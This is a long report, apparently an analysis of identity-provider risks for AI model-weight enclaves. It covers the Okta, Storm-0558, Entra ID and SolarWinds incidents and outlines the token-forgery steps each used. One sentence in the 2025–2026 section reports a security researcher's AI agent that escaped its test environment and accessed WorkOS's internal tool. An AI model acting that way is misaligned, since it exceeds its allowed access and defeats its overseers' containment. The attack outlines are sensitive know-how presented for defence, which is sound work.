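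Okta's check uses the autonomous system number (ASN), which identifies the operator of an IP address's network. Winterford reports in *Protecting Administrative Sessions in Okta* that more than 9,000 customer organisations adopted the check within three months, and that Okta then turned it on by default for all customers of its workforce product. The check covers API requests as well as the web console, so it closes the route the intruder used at BeyondTrust. An attacker can still evade it by connecting through the same operator as the administrator, which may be easy if that operator is a large home broadband company. Okta also offers a stricter version that ends the session if the IP address changes. Winterford says this version is on by default for new organisations and optional for existing ones.

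Other changes limit what an intruder can do with a stolen session. From January 2024 Okta's default settings ended administrator sessions after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity. The idle limit helps if the administrator uploads a recording and then stops work, but an administrator who keeps working may also keep the stolen token alive. Okta also introduced "protected actions", critical changes that require an administrator to authenticate again. Enabling an outside identity provider is one of them, so the feature could have stopped the intruder from activating 1Password's Google connection.

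By August 2026 Okta's Secure Identity Commitment, a running list of security improvements, included early support for device-bound session credentials in Chrome. These tie a session to a secret key on the user's device, so a token copied from a HAR file soon stops working on another machine. The feature was not yet generally available, so customers had to opt in. Okta had also released device-bound single sign-on for Windows and macOS.

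The same document lists changes inside Okta related to the original mistake. Okta now has a tool that finds service accounts in the online applications it uses, to help staff manage and replace their passwords. It manages every device that requests access to company systems, including employees' personal devices, and has tightened the rules for work laptops. It has also improved its logging so that staff can investigate an incident across several systems more quickly. Okta also changed its retention policy for support data and how it gives customers' administrators access to the support site. These changes address most of the known causes, but the descriptions come from Okta and are too brief for an outsider to judge how well the changes work.

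The network checks also cover only Okta's own pages. According to its support guidance, Okta does not directly end sessions in most connected applications when a user's network changes after login. An enclave's job console would therefore need its own check on session tokens, even with a hosted provider that protects its administrators well. A developer that operates its own provider can add a simpler barrier by making the administration pages unreachable from the internet. An attacker with a stolen token would then also need access to the enclave's network.

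### Stolen tokens in 2025 and 2026

A theft in August 2025 tested what Okta and Cloudflare had learned. Attackers broke into Salesloft, which supplied the website chatbot Drift, and stole tokens that connected the chatbot to its customers' other systems. The theft affected more than 700 organisations. Okta and Cloudflare both used Drift and kept customer records in Salesforce, an online database for sales and support.

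The attackers tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce system and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. Goodin had said this kind of limit was missing from the service account in 2023. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that the company had required such controls from its critical online software suppliers since late 2023. CyberScoop reported that many companies do not do this because setting up the restrictions often takes a lot of manual work with every supplier. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) acknowledges that Okta itself cannot apply them everywhere, since many suppliers do not offer the feature.

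The attackers had more success at Cloudflare, where they copied the text of customers' support cases in just over three minutes. This put Cloudflare's customers in the position Cloudflare had been in in 2023, when it suffered because a supplier failed to protect its support files. Cloudflare (2025) searched the stolen text for secrets and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. It also began replacing credentials every week for services connected to Salesforce, so that nobody has to decide which credentials are still in use.

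Session theft was still common in October 2026. Attackers used stolen Microsoft 365 tokens to take over 97 accounts at 79 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026). They also registered 48 devices of their own with Entra, Microsoft's identity service.

The internal tools of hosted identity companies also remained exposed. At the end of that month WorkOS, which sells login services to software companies, disclosed unauthorised access to a tool that its sales and customer-facing teams used. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) traced the access to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment.

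## Microsoft's hosted identity service: a stolen key in 2023, flaws in 2025 and 2026

The Okta intruders worked through the support desk, and customers who kept their own logs or restricted administrators' sessions could limit the damage. Customers could not have prevented three failures in Microsoft's hosted identity systems, which involved a signing key and the code that handles tokens. In 2023, spies used the stolen key to read the email of a US cabinet secretary. The flaws of 2025 and 2026 could have done more harm, but Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

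### Storm-0558 and the 2016 key

By May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese state, was reading mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), counted victims at 22 organisations and another 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The group read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and of Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, where investigators found 13 compromised accounts. The group had access to some victims' mailboxes for at least six weeks. The earliest access Microsoft found was on 15 May, but its standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier.

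The group signed its own tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, so it did not need the victims' passwords. The key's age and the separation between consumer and business accounts should both have prevented the key from working on a government mailbox.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so. Its business identity system replaced keys automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped entirely after a large outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had no alarm for keys that were too old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

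The separation failed because of a convenience feature. Customers had asked for one address from which their software could fetch the public keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided it, but did not properly update the code libraries that applications use to check tokens, so some applications could not tell the two sets of keys apart. In outline, the attack worked like this:

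1. The attacker writes a token that names a State Department employee and signs it with the consumer key.
2. The mail service looks for the matching public key in the combined list and finds it.
3. The signature verifies.
4. The mail service should now refuse the token, because a consumer key has no authority over a business account. It does not make that check, and it opens the mailbox.

Exchange Online confirmed only that the key belonged to Microsoft, without checking which of Microsoft's two identity systems it came from.

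With the key and this error, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online account. Microsoft was confident that the group had accessed only email. However, the key could also have worked on other applications that rely on Microsoft for logins, including those of other companies, if they accepted consumer accounts or checked tokens badly. An enclave's job console could have been among them if its programmers had used a faulty library. A stricter check would have rejected tokens signed with the consumer key, but no check at the console can detect a token signed with a stolen business key.

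### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. They saw unusual access to the department's mail systems on 15 June 2023, and the next day they received several alerts from a custom rule they called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records each time a program opens messages in a mailbox. Staff had identified which applications normally did this, so the rule could flag any others.

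The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later imitated the attack and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in that log.

State had the log only because it paid for Microsoft's premium government licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The licence alone would not have been enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, but State had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access.

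Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices. It did not work out until 26 June that someone was forging tokens. Meanwhile, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre acted on Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices in case the attackers had stolen tokens from them. The British investigators could not have known that the theory was wrong, because Microsoft held the evidence against it.

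On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department's investigators that the department was a victim and switched on the premium logs. These recorded only later activity, because Microsoft had not collected the earlier entries for customers without the licence. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce data to 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed the first access on 6 June.

Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, but some recipients took its warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link, but a new password does not stop an attacker who can sign tokens.

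Once Microsoft understood the attack, it was able to stop it everywhere by revoking the key, clearing stored copies of credentials derived from it and correcting the token check across its own services. The Cyber Safety Review Board dates the revocation to 24 June, two days before it says Microsoft discovered the forgery, so the exact order is unclear. The attackers almost immediately began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that they had lost access. Revocation also helped the investigation, because Microsoft's own systems no longer used the key and every new token signed with it therefore came from the attackers.

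### What the Cyber Safety Review Board could not establish

Nobody has shown how or when Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption, and was still investigating them nine months after the discovery.

In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation that gave its customers reason to think the matter was closed. It said that the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory containing the key, and that staff had moved the snapshot to a debugging system on the corporate network. Storm-0558 had taken over the account of an engineer who could open files there, and Microsoft called this the most probable way the group got the key.

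Microsoft had never found a snapshot that contained the key. It realised soon after publication that its account was inaccurate and told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November 2023, but corrected the public version only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The Board rightly disagreed, because customers who believe the supplier has found and closed the hole will judge the remaining risk very differently from those who know the hole may still be open.

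The evidence for the 2021 intrusion itself is better. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, which made software for mobile networks. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials. Storm-0558 captured a token from the device and used it to enter Microsoft's network. Between April and August 2021 the group looked for documents about identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud.

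Microsoft thinks this intrusion probably led to the theft of the key, because it is the only other time Microsoft knows of that Storm-0558 entered its network. That is weak evidence, though the group's choice of documents makes the explanation more plausible. Microsoft had no logs that could confirm it or rule it out. The review also did not determine whether the group took other keys.

A developer that ran its own identity provider could also lose a key in a crash snapshot, but if it had kept the records, it could at least search every machine that had ever held the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended logging all access to signing keys and keeping those logs for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards. A developer can adopt that rule itself if it runs its own provider, but if it uses a hosted one, it can only ask whether the vendor has done so.

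### The Board's verdict and the practice of other providers

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It reached these conclusions partly because other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Many of those companies had rebuilt their login systems after a group that Google has linked to Storm-0558 broke into Google and dozens of other companies in 2009.

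Google now records as many of its tokens as possible in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no entry there, so Google can refuse it even if its signature is valid. Software used by Amazon's cloud customers signs each request separately, and the signature authorises only that action, unlike a token that works for whoever holds it. Oracle requires each customer to sign requests with its own key pair.

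Google's method would have exposed Storm-0558's tokens at once. However, the panel noted that it does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider, because they do not check tokens against that company's database. This matters for an enclave because Microsoft could adopt the method for its own mail service while a developer's job console still depended on the token's signature.

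The panel also recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for security logs and keep them for at least six months. It wanted the companies to publish every flaw in their hosted services through the CVE system, a public catalogue of numbered software flaws. Companies had often left out flaws they could fix without customers having to do anything.

### Microsoft's changes to key storage

Microsoft had announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, and protecting signing keys became one of its objectives. By September 2024, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, the company was using hardware security modules to generate, store and automatically replace the signing keys for consumer and business accounts. If the 2016 key did leak through a memory snapshot, storing it in such a module would probably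 have prevented the leak, because the key would not normally enter the server's memory. Automatic replacement would also have retired the key years earlier.

The software that requests the signatures also needed protection. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that the consumer signing service had moved to confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory so that the host computer and its administrators cannot read it. The business service was to follow. Charlie Bell, then head of Microsoft Security, said in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) that the improvements countered the routes "that we suspect the actor used". He said "suspect" because Microsoft did not know the actual route.

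By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID. Standard libraries checked more than 94% of the Entra ID tokens used within the company, which makes another error like the one in Exchange Online less likely. Microsoft had also begun to check some tokens against records of what it had issued, and had divided many types of key so that each key covered less.

The summary of the fourth and newest progress report, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), states that three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. It also describes a hardware security module that Microsoft designed and builds into its cloud servers, with published firmware that outsiders can examine. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) put "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7%, up from about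 94% in April 2025. This measures how far Microsoft has removed secrets that an intruder in one tenant or environment could use to get into another.

These changes protect against key theft much better than the 2021 arrangements did. They are less effective against an intruder who controls the signing service while it runs. The percentages are also hard for customers to use, because only Microsoft can find out whether the remaining 1.3% is trivial or includes a secret that could be used to reach every tenant.

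### Actor tokens and the missing tenant check

In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to become an administrator in almost any Entra ID tenant. He used a genuine token that Microsoft had issued to his own test tenant, so he didn't need a stolen key.

Microsoft's services use actor tokens to communicate with one another on a user's behalf. Exchange can present an actor token to another service and act there as any user in the tenant. Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Exchange puts the signed actor token inside a second, unsigned message that names the user. The holder of one actor token can therefore impersonate any number of users for 24 hours, and nobody can revoke the token during that time.

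This design was risky even within one tenant. An error in Azure AD Graph, an old interface through which programs read and change the directory, extended the danger to all tenants. The interface verified the signature on the actor token but did not check that the token came from the same tenant as the user named in the outer message. Mollema changed the tenant number in that message and expected a refusal. Instead, the error indicated that the interface had accepted his token but could not find the user. He tried again with a user who existed and received that user's data.

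A full attack would have taken five steps:

1. Look up the victim's tenant number, which anyone can find from its domain name.
2. Find the internal number of any ordinary user there. Microsoft assigned these numbers in sequence, so an attacker could guess one within minutes or hours.
3. Write an outer message that names this user, attach an actor token from the attacker's own tenant, and ask the directory for a list of global administrators, who have full rights over the tenant.
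4. Write a second message that names one of those administrators.
5. Read or change anything in the directory as that administrator.

An attacker could often look up a user's internal number instead of guessing it. When one company invites a person from another as a guest, the inviting company's directory stores the guest's number. An attacker inside that company's tenant could read the number, use it to impersonate the guest in the guest's home tenant, and then repeat the process with the guests listed there. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have gathered enough information within minutes to compromise most tenants in the world. Microsoft's own tenant would have been one of the first compromised, because customers often invite its consultants as guests. Mollema tested the individual steps only on tenants he was allowed to use.

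At a developer that used Entra ID for its enclave, the attacker could have created an account with access to the weights and logged in normally. The attack also bypassed Conditional Access, which lets customers require, for example, that administrators use a company device. A similar rule on BeyondTrust's Okta tenant had at least forced the attacker there to look for another way in. Mollema wrote that no setting could have protected a carefully secured Entra ID tenant.

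### What the victim's logs would have shown

An attacker who only read data would have left no trace that the victim could see. Microsoft did not log the issuing of actor tokens, and any such record would have belonged to the attacker's tenant anyway. Azure AD Graph kept no request logs that customers could see. The attacker could have copied the names and details of all users, the membership of every group, the tenant's security policies and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops.

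Changes usually did leave a trace. When the attacker created an account or altered a setting, the audit log would have attributed the change to the real administrator whom the attacker was impersonating, but with the name of a Microsoft service, such as "Office 365 Exchange Online", next to the administrator's address. Mollema and two other researchers wrote a search for this mismatch that customers could run on their own logs. Before he published it, few defenders would have known to look for the mismatch.

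Microsoft reviewed its internal records and detected no abuse. This is meaningful evidence because Microsoft can see traffic that its customers cannot. Customers could search their audit logs only for changes, and only as far back as the logs went, so they had to rely on Microsoft's review to learn whether anyone had read their directories.

Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide on 17 July 2025, three days after Mollema reported it. On 6 August it stopped customers from requesting actor tokens for Azure AD Graph, so only Microsoft's internal services could still request them. It published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September, seven weeks after the fix.

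The flaw received 10.0, the highest possible severity score. Practical 365's *Death by Token* pointed out that the Secure Future Initiative, then well into its second year, had not found it. The criticism is fair, although a programme of that size will not find everything. The failure resembled the one in 2023 closely enough that a search for similar errors might have found it. In both cases Microsoft's software verified a real signature but did not check whether the signer had authority over that user. Keeping keys in hardware cannot correct such an error, because the attacker doesn't need to steal a key.

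### Code execution in Entra ID, August 2026

On 20 August 2026 Microsoft disclosed a potentially worse flaw, CVE-2026-69836, which also scored 10.0. It let an attacker run their own code inside Entra ID over the network, without logging in. The cause was unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data it receives without properly checking the data first. An attacker can craft that data to make the program carry out their commands.

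Robert Fitzpatrick, a Microsoft engineer, found the flaw. Microsoft fixed it before publishing the notice, and customers had nothing to install.

The first version of the notice listed the flaw as exploited, and news sites reported this. Markovic's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* (Help Net Security, 2026) also noted that Microsoft had not said who was behind the attacks or how many organisations they had affected. The Hacker News asked Microsoft for comment, and on 21 August the company changed the entry from "Yes" to "No". The outlet then corrected its story, *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw* (2026).

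Microsoft confirms the correction in the revision history of the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-69836 Microsoft Entra ID Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The entry for 21 August states, "This vulnerability was not exploited in the wild", and describes the correction as "an informational change only". The underlying database record, the Microsoft Security Response Center's *Microsoft Entra ID Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), shows that Microsoft sent a notification for the first version but not for the correction. Some customers may therefore have seen the first version without learning that it was corrected.

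The corrected version is very probably true, because Microsoft's engineer found the flaw internally, no public attack code existed, and a wrongly filled field is an ordinary mistake. However, *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company did not immediately explain the change. A "Yes" in that field could require a developer to close its enclave, replace the enclave's credentials and look for unauthorised accounts, while a "No" would let it carry on as before. The developer had no evidence of its own to show which was correct.

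The notice does not identify the part of Entra ID that contained the flaw, so outsiders cannot tell how close an attacker would have come to the signing keys. If the affected machines could request signatures, the attacker could have obtained valid tokens for any user those keys covered. Otherwise, the attacker might have needed further flaws to obtain them. Microsoft did score the flaw as one whose damage could have spread beyond the affected component.

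### One repair and one flaw for every customer

Microsoft has disclosed at least three other critical flaws in Entra ID in 2026. CIRCL's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) records one from January, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-83941* (2026) and *CVE-2026-62916* (2026) cover two from September.

| Flaw | Published | Score | Error | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-55241 | September 2025 | 10.0 | Directory interface accepted tokens from other tenants | None detected |
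| CVE-2026-24305 | January 2026 | 9.3 | Faulty permission check | None |
| CVE-2026-69836 | August 2026 | 10.0 | Attacker could run code without a login | None |
| CVE-2026-83941 | September 2026 | 9.9 | Missing permission check; attacker needed a basic login | None |
| CVE-2026-62916 | September 2026 | 9.1 | Attacker could bypass authentication without a login | None |

The list does not show that Entra ID is getting worse. Microsoft began to publish flaws that need no action from customers only in 2024, a few months after the Cyber Safety Review Board called for this. Microsoft says it issued 53 such notices across its cloud services between January and November 2025. It is also searching harder for flaws, with a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, settings and network together. Microsoft says its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings. Few AI developers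 would put that much effort into an identity provider that only they used.

An advantage of a hosted provider is that it can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Microsoft blocked Mollema's attack for every tenant three days after he reported it, and administrators did not have to do anything. If the same flaw had been in software that customers ran themselves, each of them would have had to learn of it and install an update. Some would have taken months, while attackers studied the update to find out what it fixed.

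In exchange, the customer gives up control. It cannot inspect the code before Microsoft puts it into service, or delay a change until others have tried it. It usually learns of a serious flaw, if at all, after the repair, so it cannot disconnect the enclave from the service while the flaw is open. It also cannot test the repair thoroughly. Mollema could probe Entra ID from outside, but Microsoft asked him to stop the day after his report, and no customer can examine the servers to see whether someone had exploited the flaw before he found it.

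Attackers also have more to gain from a flaw in a shared service. An intelligence service that finds a way into one developer's self-operated provider reaches only that developer, whereas a flaw like Mollema's would let it choose from millions of organisations, which justifies years of effort. Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox in Exchange Online but picked a few hundred, probably to avoid detection. Being one customer among so many would not protect a frontier AI developer from such a group, because its model weights would make it one of the most attractive targets.

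Separating parts of the hosted service can limit how far such an attack reaches. Mollema thought his attack probably could not have crossed from the public service into Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate versions of the service with their own signing keys. He could not test this, and he suspected that the attack would have worked between two tenants in the same national cloud. A developer that rents its identity provider would therefore be safer in an environment with separate keys and few other tenants, but Microsoft would still write the code, hold the keys and decide when to tell customers about a flaw.

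## The SolarWinds campaign of 2020: signing keys taken from self-run servers

The SolarWinds campaign is the strongest public case against self-operation. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, stole signing keys from Microsoft customers that ran their own identity provider, Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), and kept the keys on their own servers. The SVR used the keys to forge tokens, much as Storm-0558 did in 2023 with a key stolen from Microsoft.

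AD FS is Microsoft software that connects an organisation's own directory to outside services. Employees log in to AD FS, which signs SAML tokens for them. Microsoft 365 and other cloud services accept these tokens, so Microsoft's cloud was only a relying party in these attacks.

### The tampered update

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, which administrators use to monitor servers and network equipment. The attackers broke into SolarWinds' network in autumn 2019 and added malicious code to one of Orion's files. SolarWinds unknowingly signed the file with its own certificate and sent it to customers in ordinary updates, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it genuine. The attackers probably did a trial run first, judging by an earlier version of Orion, listed in CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private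 Sector* (2020), that someone had tampered with but that contained no backdoor.

Orion was a good target because administrators commonly gave it wide privileges over the systems it monitored. An intruder who controlled the Orion server could therefore often use powerful accounts elsewhere on the network.

Once installed, the backdoor contacted an internet address different for each victim. The attackers chose which victims to pursue and directed the backdoor in those networks to a second server for further instructions. The security company FireEye found that the code left unpredictable delays between its messages and shut down if it detected a system set up for analysing malware.

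These precautions weaken the case for testing a release before installing it. A short trial on a test system would probably not have revealed the malicious code. Waiting a few weeks would not have helped either, because customers installed the tampered updates between March and June 2020 and nobody exposed the code until the end of the year. CISA later advised Orion's users to install updates within 48 hours, which does not protect against a malicious release.

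Avoiding Orion was not enough to keep an organisation safe. CISA found that the attackers also guessed passwords and used poorly protected administrator credentials. Brandon Wales, then the agency's acting director, said that nearly a third of the victims had never used SolarWinds software.

### From administrator rights to forged tokens

The attackers needed several more steps to get from a monitoring server to a cloud mailbox. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* describes the middle of the sequence, which in outline was:

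1. The attackers enter the network through Orion or a stolen password.
2. They move from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's.
3. They use those rights to find the AD FS signing key and copy it.
4. On a computer of their own, they write a login token that names an employee and sign it with the copied key.
5. The cloud service verifies the signature and admits them as that employee.

Mandiant's *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against UNC2452* (2021) lists signing-key theft first among four techniques that the group and others used to move from victims' networks into Microsoft 365. In a variation, the attackers registered their own identity provider instead of stealing the key, and the cloud service then trusted that provider as well.

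Shaked Reiner, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, had already named the technique "Golden SAML", after an older attack on Windows logins known as the golden ticket. Reiner (2017), in *Golden SAML*, pointed out that an attacker with access to the account that ran AD FS could get the key without full control of the directory.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) explained in *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) that federated login depends on trust in the organisation's own machines that authenticate users and sign tokens. It did not consider the technique a flaw in SAML or in federated login itself. The agency also described a case that did not involve AD FS. Attackers had exploited a previously unknown flaw in VMware's identity servers, which customers also ran themselves, and used the servers to forge tokens.

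### Why new passwords and second factors did not help

AD FS checks the password and second factor before it signs a token, so a forger who has the key skips both checks. The forger can also write in the token that the employee passed a second-factor check.

That false statement sometimes exposed the attackers. Microsoft told investigators to search its cloud login records for entries in which the token itself had satisfied the second-factor requirement. If the organisation's AD FS server did not normally include such a statement, the entry was a strong sign of forgery.

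Changing an employee's password does not change the signing key, so attackers can use a stolen copy until the operator replaces the key. Replacing it once was not enough, because AD FS normally keeps the old key valid for a while so that relying parties can update. Microsoft told operators to shut the attackers out of the server first, then create two new keys in succession and update the cloud service's list of accepted keys.

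Even this did not necessarily remove the attackers, because they had used their forged administrator logins to add credentials to service accounts in the cloud, and those credentials did not depend on the stolen key. Some of the accounts could read every mailbox in the organisation. CISA advised any organisation that found forged tokens to treat its entire identity system as compromised and rebuild it. A developer in that position would have to set up a new identity provider from clean sources, and probably close its enclave in the meantime.

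### How many organisations lost control of their tokens

Reports of the campaign often give the number of organisations that received the update, which is far higher than the number the attackers pursued. Anne Neuberger, the White House official who led the government's response, estimated both numbers in February 2021, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The following week, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, added figures for his company's customers in written testimony to the Senate, *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Smith, 2021). He put the number of organisations that received the update at more than 17,000, slightly lower than Neuberger's estimate.

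| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Organisations that downloaded the tampered update | About 18,000 |
| US organisations that the attackers compromised further | Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies |
| Microsoft customers whose data the attackers probably accessed | 60 |
| Those among the 60 attacked with forged SAML tokens | 15%, or about nine |

The smaller groups do not all fall within the first one, because some victims never installed the update.

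The victims in the roughly nine known cases were important. Staff of Senator Ron Wyden said that the US Treasury was one of them and had lost emails from dozens of officials, according to Reuters (2021). ProPublica later reported that the attackers had used the same weakness to take data from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and the National Institutes of Health.

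The true number of stolen keys is unknown and could well be higher than Smith's figure. Microsoft could see only attacks that reached its own cloud, so it would have missed forged tokens that the attackers used at another company's service. But the figure may include cases where the attackers registered their own identity provider instead of copying a key.

In the other 85% of Microsoft's cases, the attackers obtained cloud credentials from the victim's network in other ways. Those organisations might have lost their data even with a hosted provider, because an intruder with an administrator's real credentials does not need to forge sign-in tokens.

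### How FireEye found the intrusion

FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered the campaign after finding intruders in its own network. It called Microsoft for help just after Thanksgiving 2020, and after several days the investigators traced the break-in to an Orion update that FireEye had installed. FireEye told the government and the public, and on 13 December CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion systems.

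In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021), FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said so many organisations had missed the attack because the attackers had turned to suppliers after defenders became good at blocking direct break-ins and deceptive emails.

Smith said that Microsoft had been the first to recognise the compromise in every case where it notified a victim. Organisations with their own identity servers already had the kind of evidence that the State Department had to buy from Microsoft in 2023, but they had not found the attack in it. They could have used their records to detect forged tokens, because AD FS can log each real token it issues, while a token made on the attacker's computer leaves no such entry. CISA recommended matching every cloud login to an event on the organisation's own servers and looking for tokens with unusual lifetimes, such as 24 hours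 in an organisation that normally allowed one hour.

Many victims would have struggled to make this comparison for the early months of the campaign, because Microsoft kept audit logs for only 90 days under its standard government licence. It kept them for a year under a more expensive one.

A developer that runs both the identity provider and the enclave's job console could automate the comparison, as Google does for its own services. This would stop a forger who had only a copy of the key, but not one who could also alter the provider's record of issued tokens.

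### The dispute over earlier warnings

In June 2024 ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft employee who had helped the company's most sensitive customers respond to break-ins, had warned it about the weakness years before the attack. Harris said he found the weakness after investigating a breach at a technology company in 2016. He reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company needs to fix. He said the staff declined to act because an attacker would first have to break into a server on the customer's premises. They considered that server the security boundary and did not think the later move to the cloud crossed another one.

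Harris then asked the team responsible for login products to advise customers to turn off "seamless" single sign-on, which let employees log in once for both office servers and cloud services. He said a product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers and that turning off the feature would stop federal employees from using their mandatory smart cards to reach the cloud. Harris also recalled hearing that the advice could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a large Pentagon contract and weaken its position against Okta.

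CyberArk also raised the problem in Reiner's November 2017 article and says it had contacted Microsoft staff. Mandiant researchers demonstrated attacks on AD FS at a conference in March 2019, after notifying Microsoft.

Smith told Congress that Microsoft's security staff learned of Golden SAML from the 2017 article, at the same time as the government and the rest of the industry. He also said the attackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product. When Senator Marco Rubio asked at the hearing what Microsoft had done about the weakness, Smith replied that attackers could use it only after gaining high-level access to the network. In 2024 Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings and said its assessment had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus".

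Harris had since joined CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, but others support his account. Three people who worked with him remembered his complaints from the time, and a New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned him in person.

Microsoft had a reasonable case for not calling the weakness a vulnerability, since Reiner had written in 2017 that it was not one and the NSA took a similar view in 2020. Microsoft had a much weaker case for not warning customers. They needed to know that their cloud accounts were only as safe as their own AD FS server, and Microsoft could have told them so without admitting a flaw. After the attack, it did advise customers to disable seamless sign-on, as Harris had proposed.

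An organisation that runs a vendor's identity software therefore still depends on the vendor to be frank about weaknesses in the software's design, though less than it would with a hosted provider. Golden SAML had been public for about three years when the SolarWinds attack came to light, so a customer with a capable security team could have protected its own signing key without waiting for Microsoft.

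### What would have protected the key

A hardware security module would have prevented the attackers from copying the key. Microsoft recommended one for AD FS servers in 2021, after it found FoggyWeb, malware that the same group used to steal secrets from those servers. Entrust's *Mitigating the Nobelium FoggyWeb Threat with HSMs* (2021) repeats the advice. Entrust sells such modules, but Mandiant, which has no such interest, also recommends moving the key into one, according to a summary by SecurityBrief UK. Without a module, Mandiant says, operators should assume that anyone who gains system-level control of an AD FS server has the key.

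With a module in place, the SVR would have had to stay on the AD FS server and request each signature there. This would have given defenders more time and evidence to find the intrusion. If the module kept its own log, the operator could also have compared the number of signatures with the number of logins.

A hardware security module would have done less to stop the attackers who took over VMware's identity servers, because they could have used it to sign forged tokens. This limit matters more for an enclave that holds model weights than for a mailbox that spies want to read for months, because a single forged login might be enough to start copying the weights.

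The AD FS server needs the same protection as the directory. After the attack, Microsoft advised customers to treat AD FS as "Tier 0", its term for the most sensitive machines, including domain controllers, the servers that run Active Directory. Only a few administrators should be able to log in to the AD FS server, from a few approved addresses, and other machines should not be able to reach its file-sharing service. Network limits matter because an attacker may be able to steal AD FS secrets over the network, as *Abusing AD FS Replication* (Bienstock, 2021) showed.

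These rules are weaker if the identity server is joined to the company's main directory, because a directory administrator can usually take control of any server in that directory. CISA reported that the attackers used elevated rights in Active Directory to take the signing key. An enclave can avoid this weakness by giving its identity provider a separate directory and separate administrators, and by refusing all accounts from the corporate network.

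The enclave should also have separate monitoring. CISA told organisations that had run the affected versions to treat every machine Orion monitored as compromised and to rebuild it. If a company's general monitoring system can log in to the enclave's identity server, anyone who compromises that system's supplier may be able to log in too. The enclave can instead send its logs out to the monitoring system, so that the system needs no account inside the enclave.

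Blocking outgoing connections might have helped most, because the backdoor could not receive instructions without contacting the attackers. CISA told organisations that reinstalled Orion to cut its servers off from the public internet. The block also has to cover DNS lookups, because the attackers used the replies to direct the backdoor. It would have worked even if the malicious update had passed every test, and it is far easier to apply in an enclave with few outside connections than on an ordinary office network.

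Using a hosted identity provider does not remove the risk of this kind of supplier compromise. Microsoft had also installed Orion, and the attackers got into its network and viewed some of its source code. Microsoft found no evidence that they had reached customer data or the systems that run its services. Customers of a hosted provider have no say in which outside software the provider installs.

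### The advice to move to the cloud

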